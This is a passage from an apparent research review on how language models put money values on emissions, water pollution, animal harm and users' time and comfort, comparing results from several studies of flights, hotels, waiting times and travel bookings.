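Nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, manure and sewage feed algae in rivers and lakes. The models' answers for these two pollutants ranged from a few euros to thousands of euros, with no clear pattern. The German Environment Agency's averages are far higher, at 106,806 euros for nitrogen and 92,765 euros for phosphorus. The five models that came closest to the nitrogen figure and the three that came closest to the phosphorus figure were among those with the highest answers.

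The models' answers cluster for carbon dioxide and scatter for nitrogen, which is probably the most informative result in this part of the study. One would expect this pattern if models mostly repeat numbers from their training text. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, and newspapers, companies and governments quote prices for it all the time. The damage from nitrogen depends on whether it ends up in the air, the soil or the water, and few people outside the field have ever seen a price for it. Mistakes with units may add to the scatter, since a price per kilogram repeated as a price per tonne is too low by a factor of 1,000.

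The paper's appendix lists statements about water and ecosystems for the models to judge. One is that preserving the functions of the Earth's freshwater systems is worth billions in investment, and a second version changes "billions" to "trillions". (The German for "trillions" is *Billionen*, which a model trained largely on English could easily misread.) A similar pair concerns the inherent value of ecosystems, and another statement is that preserving the rainforest is worth more than the goods that come from clearing it.

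Agreement with such a statement gives at most a loose lower bound on a total, which is of little use to an assistant. Kunkel and colleagues cite an estimate of about 58 trillion US dollars for the value derived from the world's fresh water, and add that there is no scientific consensus on such numbers. Even an exact estimate wouldn't help anyone choose between two cotton shirts, because that choice depends on the harm from using another thousand litres in a particular place.

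The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between models on the money questions. The questions may have been badly posed, or the models may have misunderstood them. Language models also handle large numbers poorly, partly because they process them as strings of tokens, and answers about ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question uses billions or trillions. Many natural resources also have no reliable figure to check an answer against.

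### What a stated price is evidence of

The price a model states is reasonable evidence of which published figures it can reproduce, and perhaps of which ones it treats as authoritative. The instruction to use "the best information available" pushes answers toward published figures, because it reads like a request for a fact.

Asking a model what a tonne of CO2 costs society is complicated even as a test of knowledge, because the published figures depend on a moral assumption. Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026), the German Environment Agency's newest table, puts the cost of a tonne emitted in 2026 at 350 euros if the welfare of people living today counts for somewhat more than that of later generations, and at 1,000 euros if all generations count equally. A model that answers 350 and one that answers 1,000 may be drawing on different rows of the same table, since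 the question doesn't specify how to weigh the generations.

A researcher could invent a pollutant, so that the model has no published figure to repeat, then describe the harm a tonne of it does (for example, the days of illness it causes and the fish it kills) and ask for a price. Varying the number of sick days would show whether the price changes with the harm.

Kunkel and colleagues call their questions "willingness to pay", but nobody in them has a budget, a bill or anything to give up, so the answers cover only the external cost, not any cost to the user.

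### Advice on a tax for cleaner water

Few other studies since 2025 ask a model to put a price on nature, though several come close. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues) measured the attitudes of five models by giving each of them sustainability questionnaires 100 times. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) had a model evaluate economic policies in 640 scenarios with different predicted effects on growth, inequality, the environment and other outcomes, but didn't ask what a cleaner environment was worth in money. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce people's choices in a home heating survey, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, was right 77% of the time on average. Doing well on this test shows that a model can predict what respondents would pay, which may be quite different from what it would recommend.

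The closest study is *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026). The researchers took a published survey in which American households voted on taxes to improve rivers and lakes, and had six models advise a family of four to vote yes or no. The tax was annual, lasted five years and was set at one of ten levels from $20 to $3,000. The researchers also varied the improvement, the place and the family's income, and collected ten answers for every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes.

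The table shows the fitted willingness to pay, in dollars a year, for raising water quality by one level on a six-level scale. The models' figures are for a family earning $75,000, about the average income in the human sample.

| | Family's own watershed | A watershed elsewhere | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| Survey respondents | 316 | 165 | 300 |

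Across all nine combinations of improvement and place, Sonnet 5's figures average about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. The comparison is approximate, partly because the respondents' own watersheds varied in size. For incomes between $35,000 and $75,000, a 10% rise in income raised the models' figures by roughly 10 to 22%, whereas in surveys of people the increase is usually well below 10%.

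These figures mix the two sides that Kunkel and colleagues' questions keep separate. The family pays the tax and enjoys the cleaner river, and so do its neighbours. The column for a watershed elsewhere comes closest to measuring an external benefit, because the family doesn't live there, although it might visit or like knowing that the water is clean. Sonnet 5 advised paying 40% as much for the distant watershed as for the local one, and Terra advised 57%. The respondents were willing to pay 52%. On this one comparison, the models' discount for distance looks fairly similar to the respondents', although the amounts they advised paying do not.

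Sonnet 5 and Terra also passed every coherence test that the researchers could score. For example, they voted yes less often as the tax rose, and they valued the whole region at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Alexander and Kling stress that coherent answers aren't necessarily correct. A rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a reduction for distance, could pass the same tests.

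The older models' answers can depend heavily on the form of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, including those at $3,000 a year. When the researchers instead asked it for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, even though the family in that question was richer, with an income of $100,000. A tendency to say yes could explain the votes, but the researchers haven't yet checked this by swapping the order of the two options.

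The open question also had a weakness, because the answers depended on the reply format. When the models could reason before naming a sum, instead of replying with only a number, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. Kunkel and colleagues allowed only a number. If reasoning raised the models' carbon prices by a similar factor, an answer of 120 euros would rise to around 300, and the reply format would explain the apparent gap between that model and the official damage estimate.

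## What models charge for the user's time, comfort and money

To spare the neighbours some noise, an assistant might make its user wait longer for a delivery or pay extra for a quiet van. We can infer how much the model values avoiding the noise only if we know how much it values the user's time or money. Researchers have measured this for dozens of models, mostly with choices about appointments and hotel rooms. Their experiments cover only the user's side, because nobody outside the transaction gains or loses in any of them.

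### An hour of waiting

Cedro and colleagues wrote four short scenarios in which the model makes every decision for the user. In the waiting scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment, has no other plans that day, and can get part of the fee back by sitting in a waiting room with snacks and a bathroom. In the other three, the user can walk to a different address, wait longer for a food delivery, or take a painful but harmless electric shock in an experiment. The table gives the reward in euros at which each model accepted the offer half the time.

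| Model | 60 minutes' wait | 5 km walk | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | below 0.10 | above 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

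The highest price a model puts on an hour's wait is about 55 times the lowest. All six models date from around 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the table is better evidence of how far models can disagree than of what a current assistant would do.

A model's price for one hour may not apply to each hour of a longer wait. Llama switched at €0.96 for one hour, but it also accepted waits of up to five hours for about one euro. That looks more like accepting anything above a euro than valuing each hour. Gemini also accepted five hours for about a euro, but that fits a constant rate of 20 cents an hour.

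He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the method most recently, in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*. They kept the waiting scenario, added a sentence placing the user in one of 193 countries, and offered between $1 and $25 for the hour in 49 equal steps. The table gives the average dollar price for the countries of four continents, over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Africa | Asia | North America | Europe |
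|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 18.5 |

The models seem to disagree less than the older ones did, but this is partly due to the narrow range of offers. The researchers recorded any price above $25 as $25 and any price below $1 as $1. Mistral Large 3 reached the $25 maximum in all 193 countries under one wording, so its true averages are probably higher, and GLM's African average is close to the $1 minimum.

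All five models put the highest price on the time of users in Europe, and four put the lowest on the time of users in Africa. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income accounts for more than 80% of the variation in price between countries. Economists often value time by the earnings a person gives up, and these two models' answers are consistent with that. In a trial run, Gemini 3.5 priced an Afghan user's hour at less than $1 and a Swiss user's at about $24.

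#### An hour on the road

Waiting-room prices measure willingness to accept. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, measured willingness to pay by having GPT-4o rank 13 options for the same drive that differed in toll, travel time and whether trucks were on the road. They told the model to answer as a driver with a specified wage, age, sex, education and reason for travelling. Their logit model treats each ranking as a series of choices, in which the driver picks the best of the 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on.

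GPT-4o would pay an average of $7.92 in tolls to save an hour. The tolls and travel times came from an earlier survey of American drivers, whose answers valued an hour at between $6.02 and $10.56, adjusted for inflation. Raising the driver's wage from $15 to $50 an hour increased the model's price only from $6.74 to $8.77.

The researchers then raised the tolls and kept the travel times the same. The tolls averaged about $6.60 for each hour saved in the original survey and $48.50 in the most expensive version. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business, the fitted equations put the value of an hour of her time at about $8 with the original tolls and about $43 with the highest.

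A model with a fixed value of time would have kept to $8 and bought fewer fast trips. A model that only compared each toll with the others on the list would make the same choices after every toll was multiplied by about 7.3. The fit would then return a cost weight about 7.3 times smaller, and so a price of time about 7.3 times larger. GPT-4o's price rose by a factor of about 5.4, so it behaved more like the second model than the first. Human respondents also give higher values of time when saving time costs more in the options they are shown, so the model may have picked this up from people.

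### Walking, hunger and pain

Cedro and colleagues point out that walking 5 km takes about an hour, and that five of their six models priced the walk and the wait at a similar order of magnitude, with GPT-4o the exception. But the ratio between the two prices is larger for Gemini, at about 13 to 1, than for GPT-4o, at about 4 to 1, with the walk priced higher in both cases. Gemini's gap is easy to miss because both of its prices are so small.

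Every model except Mixtral priced an hour's delay to a meal at three to eleven times as much as an hour in the waiting room. The higher price is sensible because, in the prompt, the user has no food at home and the shops are closed until the next day. Mixtral accepted the delay for every sum offered.

The models agree least about pain. Dividing the price of the shock by the price of the wait gives an exchange rate without money in it. For GPT-4o, the shock is as bad as 28 hours of waiting. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it is as bad as 26 minutes. A tendency to price everything high would cancel out of this ratio, so these two models differ in how they rank the discomforts themselves. (They may also react differently to the setting, because the shock belongs to a social science experiment and the wait to an ordinary appointment.)

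### Features of a hotel room

Reusens and colleagues took their hotel rooms from a 2015 study by Lorenzo Masiero and two co-authors, which estimated how much guests of a Hong Kong hotel would pay for various features. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The table compares the guests' estimates with those for the three models, in Hong Kong dollars a night. The models' figures are averages over two runs, one with each order of the rooms. The prompt contained no information about the user.

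| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the mini bar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

The models put a lower price than the guests did on the view and the higher floor, and a higher price on club access and free cancellation. This is possibly because a list of services is easier to appreciate in text than a view is, and because the club has the longest description in the prompt. Some of these prices are averages of very different results for different room orders. GPT-4o's price for the view was HK$116 with the rooms in one order and HK$365 in the other.

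None of these features is environmental. The paper cites a 2012 study of what guests pay for hotels' green initiatives, but its own rooms have no green label, energy rating or emissions figure, and neither do Kireyev's hotels.

Kireyev used 179 real hotels in New York, at prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. He built 1,800 choices between two hotels and 1,800 between three, and showed each choice to 28 models with the hotels listed in two different orders. Each hotel came with ten details, including its star rating, neighbourhood, review score and breakfast. The main results come from the choices between two hotels.

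The estimates for twenty of the models were precise enough to put a price on one extra point on the ten-point review scale. With the logarithmic price term and the reference rate of $250 a night, that price ranges from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269.

The median model therefore puts a higher price on a review point than on the $250 room. These figures are slopes at $250, though, and are accurate only for small differences in score. Under the logarithmic formula, a model with a slope of W dollars would accept a whole extra point as compensation for a rise in the room price from $250 to

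$250 × exp(W/250).

This comes to about $384 for GPT-5.4, whose slope is $107, and more than $18,000 for Phi-4 Mini. No room in the test cost close to $18,000, so the Phi-4 Mini figure probably means that price had little effect on its choices. The gap between the highest and lowest prices also depends on the form of the price term. With a constant weight per dollar, the highest is about 31 times the lowest instead of 16 times, although the models rank in nearly the same order.

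The amount the user pays doesn't depend on either formula. Choosing from the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms at an average of $393.

The models also spent some of the money on brands. Eleven models preferred all five of the big hotel chains to an independent hotel with the same price, stars, reviews and other listed features, and the number fell to seven when Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. A test of carbon prices would need to leave brand names off the options, or at least shuffle them among the options. Otherwise, a preference for an airline or carrier that happens to be cleaner would look like concern for emissions.

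### Models with no price to measure

Kireyev's screen for position bias excluded five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the hotel shown earlier between 88% and 100% of the time, above his cut-off of 85%. The highest rate among the models he kept was 80.7%, for Mistral-Nemo 12B, so moving the cut-off a few points either way would have excluded the same models.

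Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 didn't help much. Four of the five models still chose the first hotel about 90% of the time or more. Qwen3 0.6B dropped to 52%, close to an even split, but the hotels' features explained almost none of its choices. All five models are small, but size doesn't fully explain the failures, since Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B passed while both 8B Llamas failed.

If a model always picks the first option, whoever orders the list decides what it buys. The model will seem willing to pay any fare for a cleaner flight when that flight is listed first, and indifferent to the climate when it is listed last. Its choices don't imply a price on emissions in either case.

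Reusens and colleagues had the same problem and dropped four smaller models because their choices followed the order of the rooms, bore little relation to the features or implied a preference for paying more. Published prices therefore come from the models that behave most like consumers, but cheap assistants may run on models like the excluded ones.

A model can pass a screen and still be sensitive to order. Several Qwen3 models passed with a rate near 20%, which means they usually chose the later hotel. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports shopping experiments in which 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order when price and rating were equal, mostly in favour of the product they viewed second.

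In the same experiments, a small price difference was enough to shift the models' choices, but doubling the price had only a modest effect on how often they chose the cheaper product. If a model reacts mainly to which product is cheaper, as these results suggest, its choices contain little information about what a dollar is worth to it. A logit model will still produce an implied price, but that price will depend heavily on the price differences the researcher included, just as GPT-4o's value of time depended on the tolls.

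### A user who has booked cheap rooms before

A real assistant will often know what its user bought last time. Reusens and colleagues added earlier bookings to the prompt and fitted the prices again. After three bookings in which the user took the cheaper room, most of the prices fell. The price of club access fell for all three models, but the price of the view rose for all three. A single clear example of a cheap choice lowered every price for Llama and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but for GPT-4o it raised every price except the mini bar's.

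Three expensive bookings had a much larger effect, multiplying the price of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The difference is partly arithmetic, because increasing the weight on cost can only shrink a price towards zero, while reducing the weight towards zero can raise the price without limit.

A price for emissions would change in the same way. If a history of expensive rooms halves the model's weight on cost, its carbon price doubles even though its weight on emissions hasn't changed.

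### How good the human benchmarks are

Kireyev also collected estimates of what a review point is worth to people and converted them to his $250 room. Studies of how hotels' posted prices move with their scores give roughly $2 to $22. Estimates from real bookings run from zero to about $30 for a point on one platform's scale, or $61 if scores on several platforms rise together. Even the lowest value among the 20 models, Gemma2 9B's, is above that range.

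The comparison is rough because a hotel's posted price reflects the number of rooms it has to fill as well as what guests would pay. People searching for a hotel also don't see every detail of two rooms side by side. They pay with their own money, too, which Kireyev gives as a plausible reason for the models' higher prices. He hasn't yet asked people to choose between his pairs of hotels, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

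The gap is smaller in some studies that gave models the same options as people. GPT-4o's value of driving time falls inside the human range, and some of the Hong Kong prices are higher than people's while others are lower. But giving models the same options doesn't always close the gap, since the models that Alexander and Kling tested advised paying four to six times as much for clean water as the survey respondents would. Models often seem to overpay on a user's behalf, but not for everything or by a consistent factor.

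### Capability goes with consistency

Kireyev checked whether more capable models converge on similar prices, using a public capability index that covers 18 of the models that passed his screen. The hotels' features better explained the choices of models with higher scores (a correlation of 0.63), and those models also put more weight on price (0.71). The price that models put on a review point showed no reliable relationship with the index.

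More capable models have a larger scale factor s in the logit formula, which means they act on their trade-offs more consistently, but capability does not determine what those trade-offs are. In the GPT-5.4 family, the implicit price of a review point is $107 for the full model, $222 for Mini and $500 for Nano, so a company that switched to Nano to save money would also change what its customers spend on hotels.

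The evidence for consistency is stronger than the evidence that capability has no bearing on the prices. The correlation between the index and the price of a review point ran from −0.35 to 0.03 across the subsets of models he tried. These subsets had at most 18 models, so he could easily have missed a moderate tendency for better models to put a lower price on a review point. Most of the 28 models are small open-weight ones, so the sample provides little evidence about differences among the strongest models.

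### What a price of harm takes over from the user's side

Suppose an assistant is evenly split between two deliveries, one of which takes half an hour longer but spares a neighbour an hour of engine noise. The choice values avoiding the noise at half an hour of the user's time. If half an hour costs half as much as an hour, that is about €5.50 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for waiting and 10 cents at Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Two models could therefore make the same choice and still appear to differ 55-fold in the value they put on a neighbour's quiet, only because the result was converted into euros. When a test trades harm against time, it is safer to report the result in minutes, or to measure the same model's price for waiting in the same prompt.

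Prices in money have a similar weakness. A model that puts little weight on money will pay a lot for everything, including a lower-emission flight. If Phi-4 Mini paid $1,000 to avoid a tonne of emissions and GPT-5.4 paid $300 (neither figure is real), Phi-4 Mini would appear to value the reduction more than three times as highly. But Phi-4 Mini would be giving up the equivalent of about 0.9 review points for the tonne and GPT-5.4 about 2.8, so GPT-5.4 would be putting more weight on emissions relative to the user's comfort. A study of external costs should therefore include at least one ordinary comfort among the attributes, so that readers can tell whether a high carbon price reflects a high weight on carbon or a low weight on money.

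The price a model puts on an hour of the user's time also depends on where the user lives. On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro's price is nearly three times as high for a user in Europe as for a user in Africa, and GLM-5.2's is almost six times as high. If each model put the same dollar price on a harm everywhere, its hourly prices would imply that a user in Africa should wait longer than a user in Europe, by the same factor, to prevent that harm. Many people would find that unfair, even though the model would be treating the victims equally.

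*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how sellers can influence AI shoppers, calls its dollar figures a "prompt-conditional price equivalent" rather than willingness to pay. That label is reasonable for the prices of comfort in these studies, and it should also apply to any price of harm calculated from them.

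## Choices that set emissions and other outside harms against the user's money or convenience

The most direct evidence on how models price harm to outsiders comes from two experiments in which a model chooses for a user and both the harm and the user's interests are involved. Arunasalam and colleagues had models pick a flight from a list showing fares and emissions, and the choices give loose bounds on a carbon price. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had models book holiday activities, some of which exploit animals. These bookings don't give a price, but they show some of what influences the models' choices.

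### Four flights to Los Angeles

In the flight task, the user asks which of four return tickets from New York to pick. The dates are identical and the airlines have numbers instead of names, so the options differ only in fare, emissions and position in the list.

| Flight | Fare | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| A | $400, $420 or $440 | 410 kg |
| B | $419 | 450 kg |
| C | $429 | 435 kg |
| D | $400 | 450 kg |

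The researchers asked six models the question 100 times each in August and September 2024, and also asked 100 people in the United States. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose flight A, which has the lowest emissions, about half the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o chose it in at most 17% of runs, and Llama 2 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose it. All six models are now old, so these shares are not a guide to current assistants.

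Of the human participants, 28% chose flight A, close to the 25% expected from random picks among four flights. The researchers warn that participants may have guessed the ethical purpose of such tasks and answered accordingly.

### From fares to prices per tonne

Arunasalam and colleagues tried three fares for flight A in a pre-study and chose one for the main run. They describe flight A in that run as more expensive, so its fare must have been $420 or $440. They don't calculate a carbon price, but comparing flight A with flight D, the cheapest, gives the thresholds already worked out for a saving of 40 kg, which are $500 a tonne at a fare of $420 and $1,000 at $440.

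| Fare of flight A | Choosing A implies a price of | Choosing D implies a price of |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | zero or more | zero |
| $420 | $500 or more | $500 or less |
| $440 | $1,000 or more | $1,000 or less |

At $400, flight D is a dominated option because it costs the same as flight A and emits more. That fare can show whether emissions affect a model's choice, but not what price the model puts on them.

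The refusals by Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore don't show that these models give emissions no weight. A model that acted on a price of 50 to 200 euros a tonne, the range most models gave Kunkel and colleagues, would also reject flight A every time.

A share between zero and one half is hardly more informative, because it depends on how decisive the model is as well as on its price. Take the 17%, assume a fare of $420, and suppose the model was choosing only between flights A and D. In the logit formula,

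P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(0.04p − 20)))

where p is the price per tonne and s is the weight on a dollar. With s = 0.5, a share of 17% gives a price of about $421 a tonne. With s = 0.1, the same share gives about $104. Only the answers at several fares can separate the two.

On the same assumption, the half shares for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would imply prices of about $500 a tonne, or $1,000 if the fare was $440. Either would be several times what a tonne should cost according to most models' answers. But these figures are prices only if the share falls as the fare rises. The order of the options may also have affected the shares, since Flight A was listed first and all six models were sensitive to order.

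The three fares also don't test any price between zero and $500 a tonne, the range where most stated prices fall. If flight A saved 200 kg, surcharges of $10, $20, $40 and $80 would test prices of $50, $100, $200 and $400 a tonne.

### Flights that no carbon price justifies

If only fares and emissions matter, and every tonne has the same price, nobody should choose flight B or flight C. Flight B costs $19 more than flight D and emits just as much. Flight C costs $29 more than D and saves 15 kg, which is worthwhile only above

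$29 / 0.015 = $1,933 a tonne.

Anyone who puts that high a price on emissions should take flight A instead. If flight A costs $420, it is both cheaper and cleaner than C. If it costs $440, it is $11 more expensive than C and saves another 25 kg, which is worth it for anyone who values avoiding a tonne of emissions at more than $440.

Some of the models seem to have chosen B or C anyway. Arunasalam and colleagues found that the distribution of choices differed significantly between every pair of models. Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both avoided flight A, so if both had always booked D, their results would have been identical. At least one of them must therefore have booked B or C in a fair number of runs. The same reasoning applies, a little less strictly, to Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both chose flight A about half the time.

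A model may choose flight C as a compromise, because its $440 fare falls between those of the cheapest and the cleanest flights. It may also favour a particular letter or position in the list. In either case, the bounds in the table don't apply, because they assume that the model is weighing fares against emissions, and a model doing that wouldn't choose a flight that costs $19 more for the same emissions.

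### A fruit basket, batteries and a restaurant tip

Three other tasks in the same study had models spend the user's money in ways that might benefit someone else. In one, the user wants a fruit basket as a gift and can buy roughly the same basket from a supermarket for $45 or from a local farmers' market. When the farmers' market charged $50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose it, as did 76% of the people, while the other five models chose it at most 5% of the time. At $55, no model chose the farmers' market.

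Claude's premium for the farmers' market is therefore between $5 and $10. This is the narrowest price range in the study, and two fares on either side of the switching point were enough to find it. The five other models would pay less than $5, or only slightly more.

It is less clear what the premium buys. The user might get fresher fruit or a nicer gift. The money goes to the farmer, who is the seller rather than a third party. A shorter journey for the fruit might reduce emissions, but the prompt contains nothing about transport, and the researchers classed the task under financial priorities rather than the environment. The result is best read as the price of the words "local farmer's market", and it shows that even a short list of prices can put upper and lower bounds on a premium.

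In the battery task, one retailer charges $12.50 and sells its customers' data, and another charges $15.00 and doesn't. All six models chose the more expensive retailer every time, compared with 70% of the people. It cost 20% more, whereas flight A cost only 5% or 10% more than the cheapest flight. But the data is mainly the user's own, and the user's choice doesn't affect other customers' privacy unless enough shoppers leave a retailer to change its policy. The task therefore measures a benefit to the user, and because the models always paid the extra $2.50, it shows only that they would pay at least that much for the user's privacy.

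The wording may also explain part of the difference between the battery and flight results. The battery prompt describes one retailer as "less privacy-protective" and gives the reason, while the flight prompt only lists emissions in kilograms. A fairer comparison would describe the higher-emission airline in equally plain words, or replace the description of the battery retailers with a number.

The third task was to add a tip to a restaurant bill. People tipped 19.1% on average. The two models that never paid for the cleaner flight came closest, Gemini 1.5 Pro with 18.9% and Llama 2 with 18.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which paid for it about half the time, tipped 15.6%. A tip isn't an externality either, because it follows a convention and the waiter is part of the transaction. Still, the results make it hard to call any of these models simply generous or stingy with the user's money.

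Arunasalam and colleagues also asked models to invest $500 in a casino chain, an electric car company and an AI startup. GPT-3.5 put the most money into the casino, and Llama 3.1 favoured the car company. Shares in all three cost $50 and had been rising, so the user gave up no obvious return by avoiding the casino. The models' choices therefore can't be used to work out what price they put on the harm from gambling.

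### Bookings that involve animals

Brazilek and colleagues had ten models act as travel agents, with tools to search a list of activities, read the details, check availability and buy tickets. The purchases were simulated, but calling a purchasing tool is closer to real behaviour than choosing a lettered answer.

The 13 scenarios each offer six to eight activities. In the Seville scenario, the user sounds enthusiastic and asks for an authentic local spectacle, without mentioning animal welfare. Two of the seven options involve bulls: a seat at a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds bulls for fighting. The other five include a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral.

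Each scenario comes in four versions: the original, one that swaps prices so that the harmful activity is no longer cheaper, one that swaps ratings so that it is no longer rated higher, and one that reverses the order of the list. Each version was run three times, so every model made 156 choices. Picking at random would avoid the harmful activities 65% of the time.

The researchers ran everything twice, once describing the agent's employer as a neutral booking service and once as a travel company that favours experiences that are good for people, animals and places. The second description didn't list which activities to avoid. The table shows the share of runs in which the model didn't book a harmful activity, for six of the ten models. A few of these figures were calculated from the reported gains, so they may be off by a percentage point.

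| Model | Neutral company | Ethical company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 88% to 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19% | 88% to 96% |

With the neutral company, nine of the ten models scored significantly below 65%, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched that figure. The scores may slightly overstate how often some models avoided the harm, because runs in which the agent bought nothing counted as avoiding it. Agents completed a purchase in 87% to 100% of runs, so up to 13 points of a model's score could come from runs with no purchase.

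#### Why the bookings don't give a price

Prices vary between the versions, but the researchers report pooled results. Separate results would help only a little, because swapping the prices gives two arrangements rather than a series of rising premiums.

The larger problem is that nobody has measured, in dollars, what the user loses when the model avoids the harm. The researchers wrote each scenario so that the harmful activity is the closest match to the request. Someone who wants a traditional Seville spectacle loses something if they get a rooftop tour instead. A model that books the bullfight has put the better match ahead of the bulls, but we can't use that choice to bound the price it puts on the harm without knowing what the match is worth. Similarly, a choice between flights can't bound a model's carbon price if the surcharge is unknown.

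For the same reason, 65% isn't a neutral standard. An agent that simply picked the closest match would score far below it without having any preference about animals. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding out what human travel agents would book in the same scenarios.

Measuring a price would require two activities that match the request equally well. For example, a user who wants to meet elephants in Chiang Mai could choose between a camp that offers rides and one where visitors only watch. A researcher could raise the price of the watching camp in steps until the model switches to the riding camp. The price difference at that point would be what the model makes its user pay to avoid one elephant ride.

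#### Some animals more than others

The scores differ widely between activities. With the neutral company, the ten models on average avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but the marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. Since the harmful activity is the best match in every scenario, a preference for good matches doesn't easily explain these gaps, though some of the variation could still come from how close the match is or how attractive the alternatives are.

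Brazilek and colleagues tested another explanation, that models avoid activities criticized for their treatment of animals. They combined three measures into an index for each activity: the share of web searches about it that concern animal welfare, the share of news articles about it that do, and how often its Wikipedia article uses welfare terms. Models avoided activities with higher scores more often (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of welfare coverage was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.30 that could easily be due to chance.

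This fits the idea that a model's choices reflect what its training text mostly discusses. Even if a marine park is often criticized, far more may be written about its tickets and opening hours. If so, the weight a model gives to an animal's suffering would depend on how people usually write about the activity, and it would give very little weight to suffering at a cruel but obscure attraction.

The evidence for this is thin, however, because it comes from only 13 scenarios and the correlation is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.039). The index also measures publicity rather than suffering. The activities that attract the most criticism may be the most cruel, in which case models that avoided them would be responding to the harm. Independent ratings of how cruel each activity is would help distinguish these explanations.

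#### The company's wishes

The ethical company description raised the scores by 48 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 went from booking a harmful activity in most runs to avoiding them in about nine runs out of ten, with the same activities and the same request from the user. So the low scores with the neutral company don't mean that the models couldn't recognise a harmful activity.

GPT-5.5 may have been following the preference the company expressed, rather than revealing a high weight on animals that the neutral prompt failed to bring out. Newer models tend to be better at following such hints. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, the two oldest models, gained the least (17 and 22 points), as one would expect if instruction-following explains much of the effect. A price measured with the ethical company would therefore at least partly reflect the company's preference.

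The company that deploys an assistant also influences the price the assistant puts on harm to others. When a user buys a ticket for an activity that harms an animal, a few lines of text from the company affect how the assistant weighs that harm, even though the company may never see the booking. A study of carbon prices should therefore report the full instructions given to the model, including any description of the business it works for.

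### Showing emissions to people and to models

The flight task gives emissions as a plain number of kilograms, and people seem to pay little attention to numbers in that form. *Effects of emissions labels on consumer choice of lower-emission flights* reports an experiment in which 1,000 people chose hypothetical holidays from a booking site without being told the study was about the environment. Showing emissions in kilograms made no difference to their choices. A label comparing each flight's emissions with those of the other flights, with or without the number of trees needed to absorb the difference, raised the share choosing low-emission flights by 4 to 6 percentage points.

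*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people in which a language model wrote the explanations for recommended products. When the explanation only disclosed that an option was sustainable, people chose at random. When it described the good consequences or mentioned that other people choose such options, the odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled.

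Both studies measure people, so they don't give a price for any model, but they suggest a check that would be easy to run on one. Adding the label "40 kg less than the cheapest flight" to flight A doesn't change the flight, so a model with a stable carbon price should accept the same surcharge with or without the label. If the model accepts twice the surcharge when the label is present, the measured price depends partly on the label.

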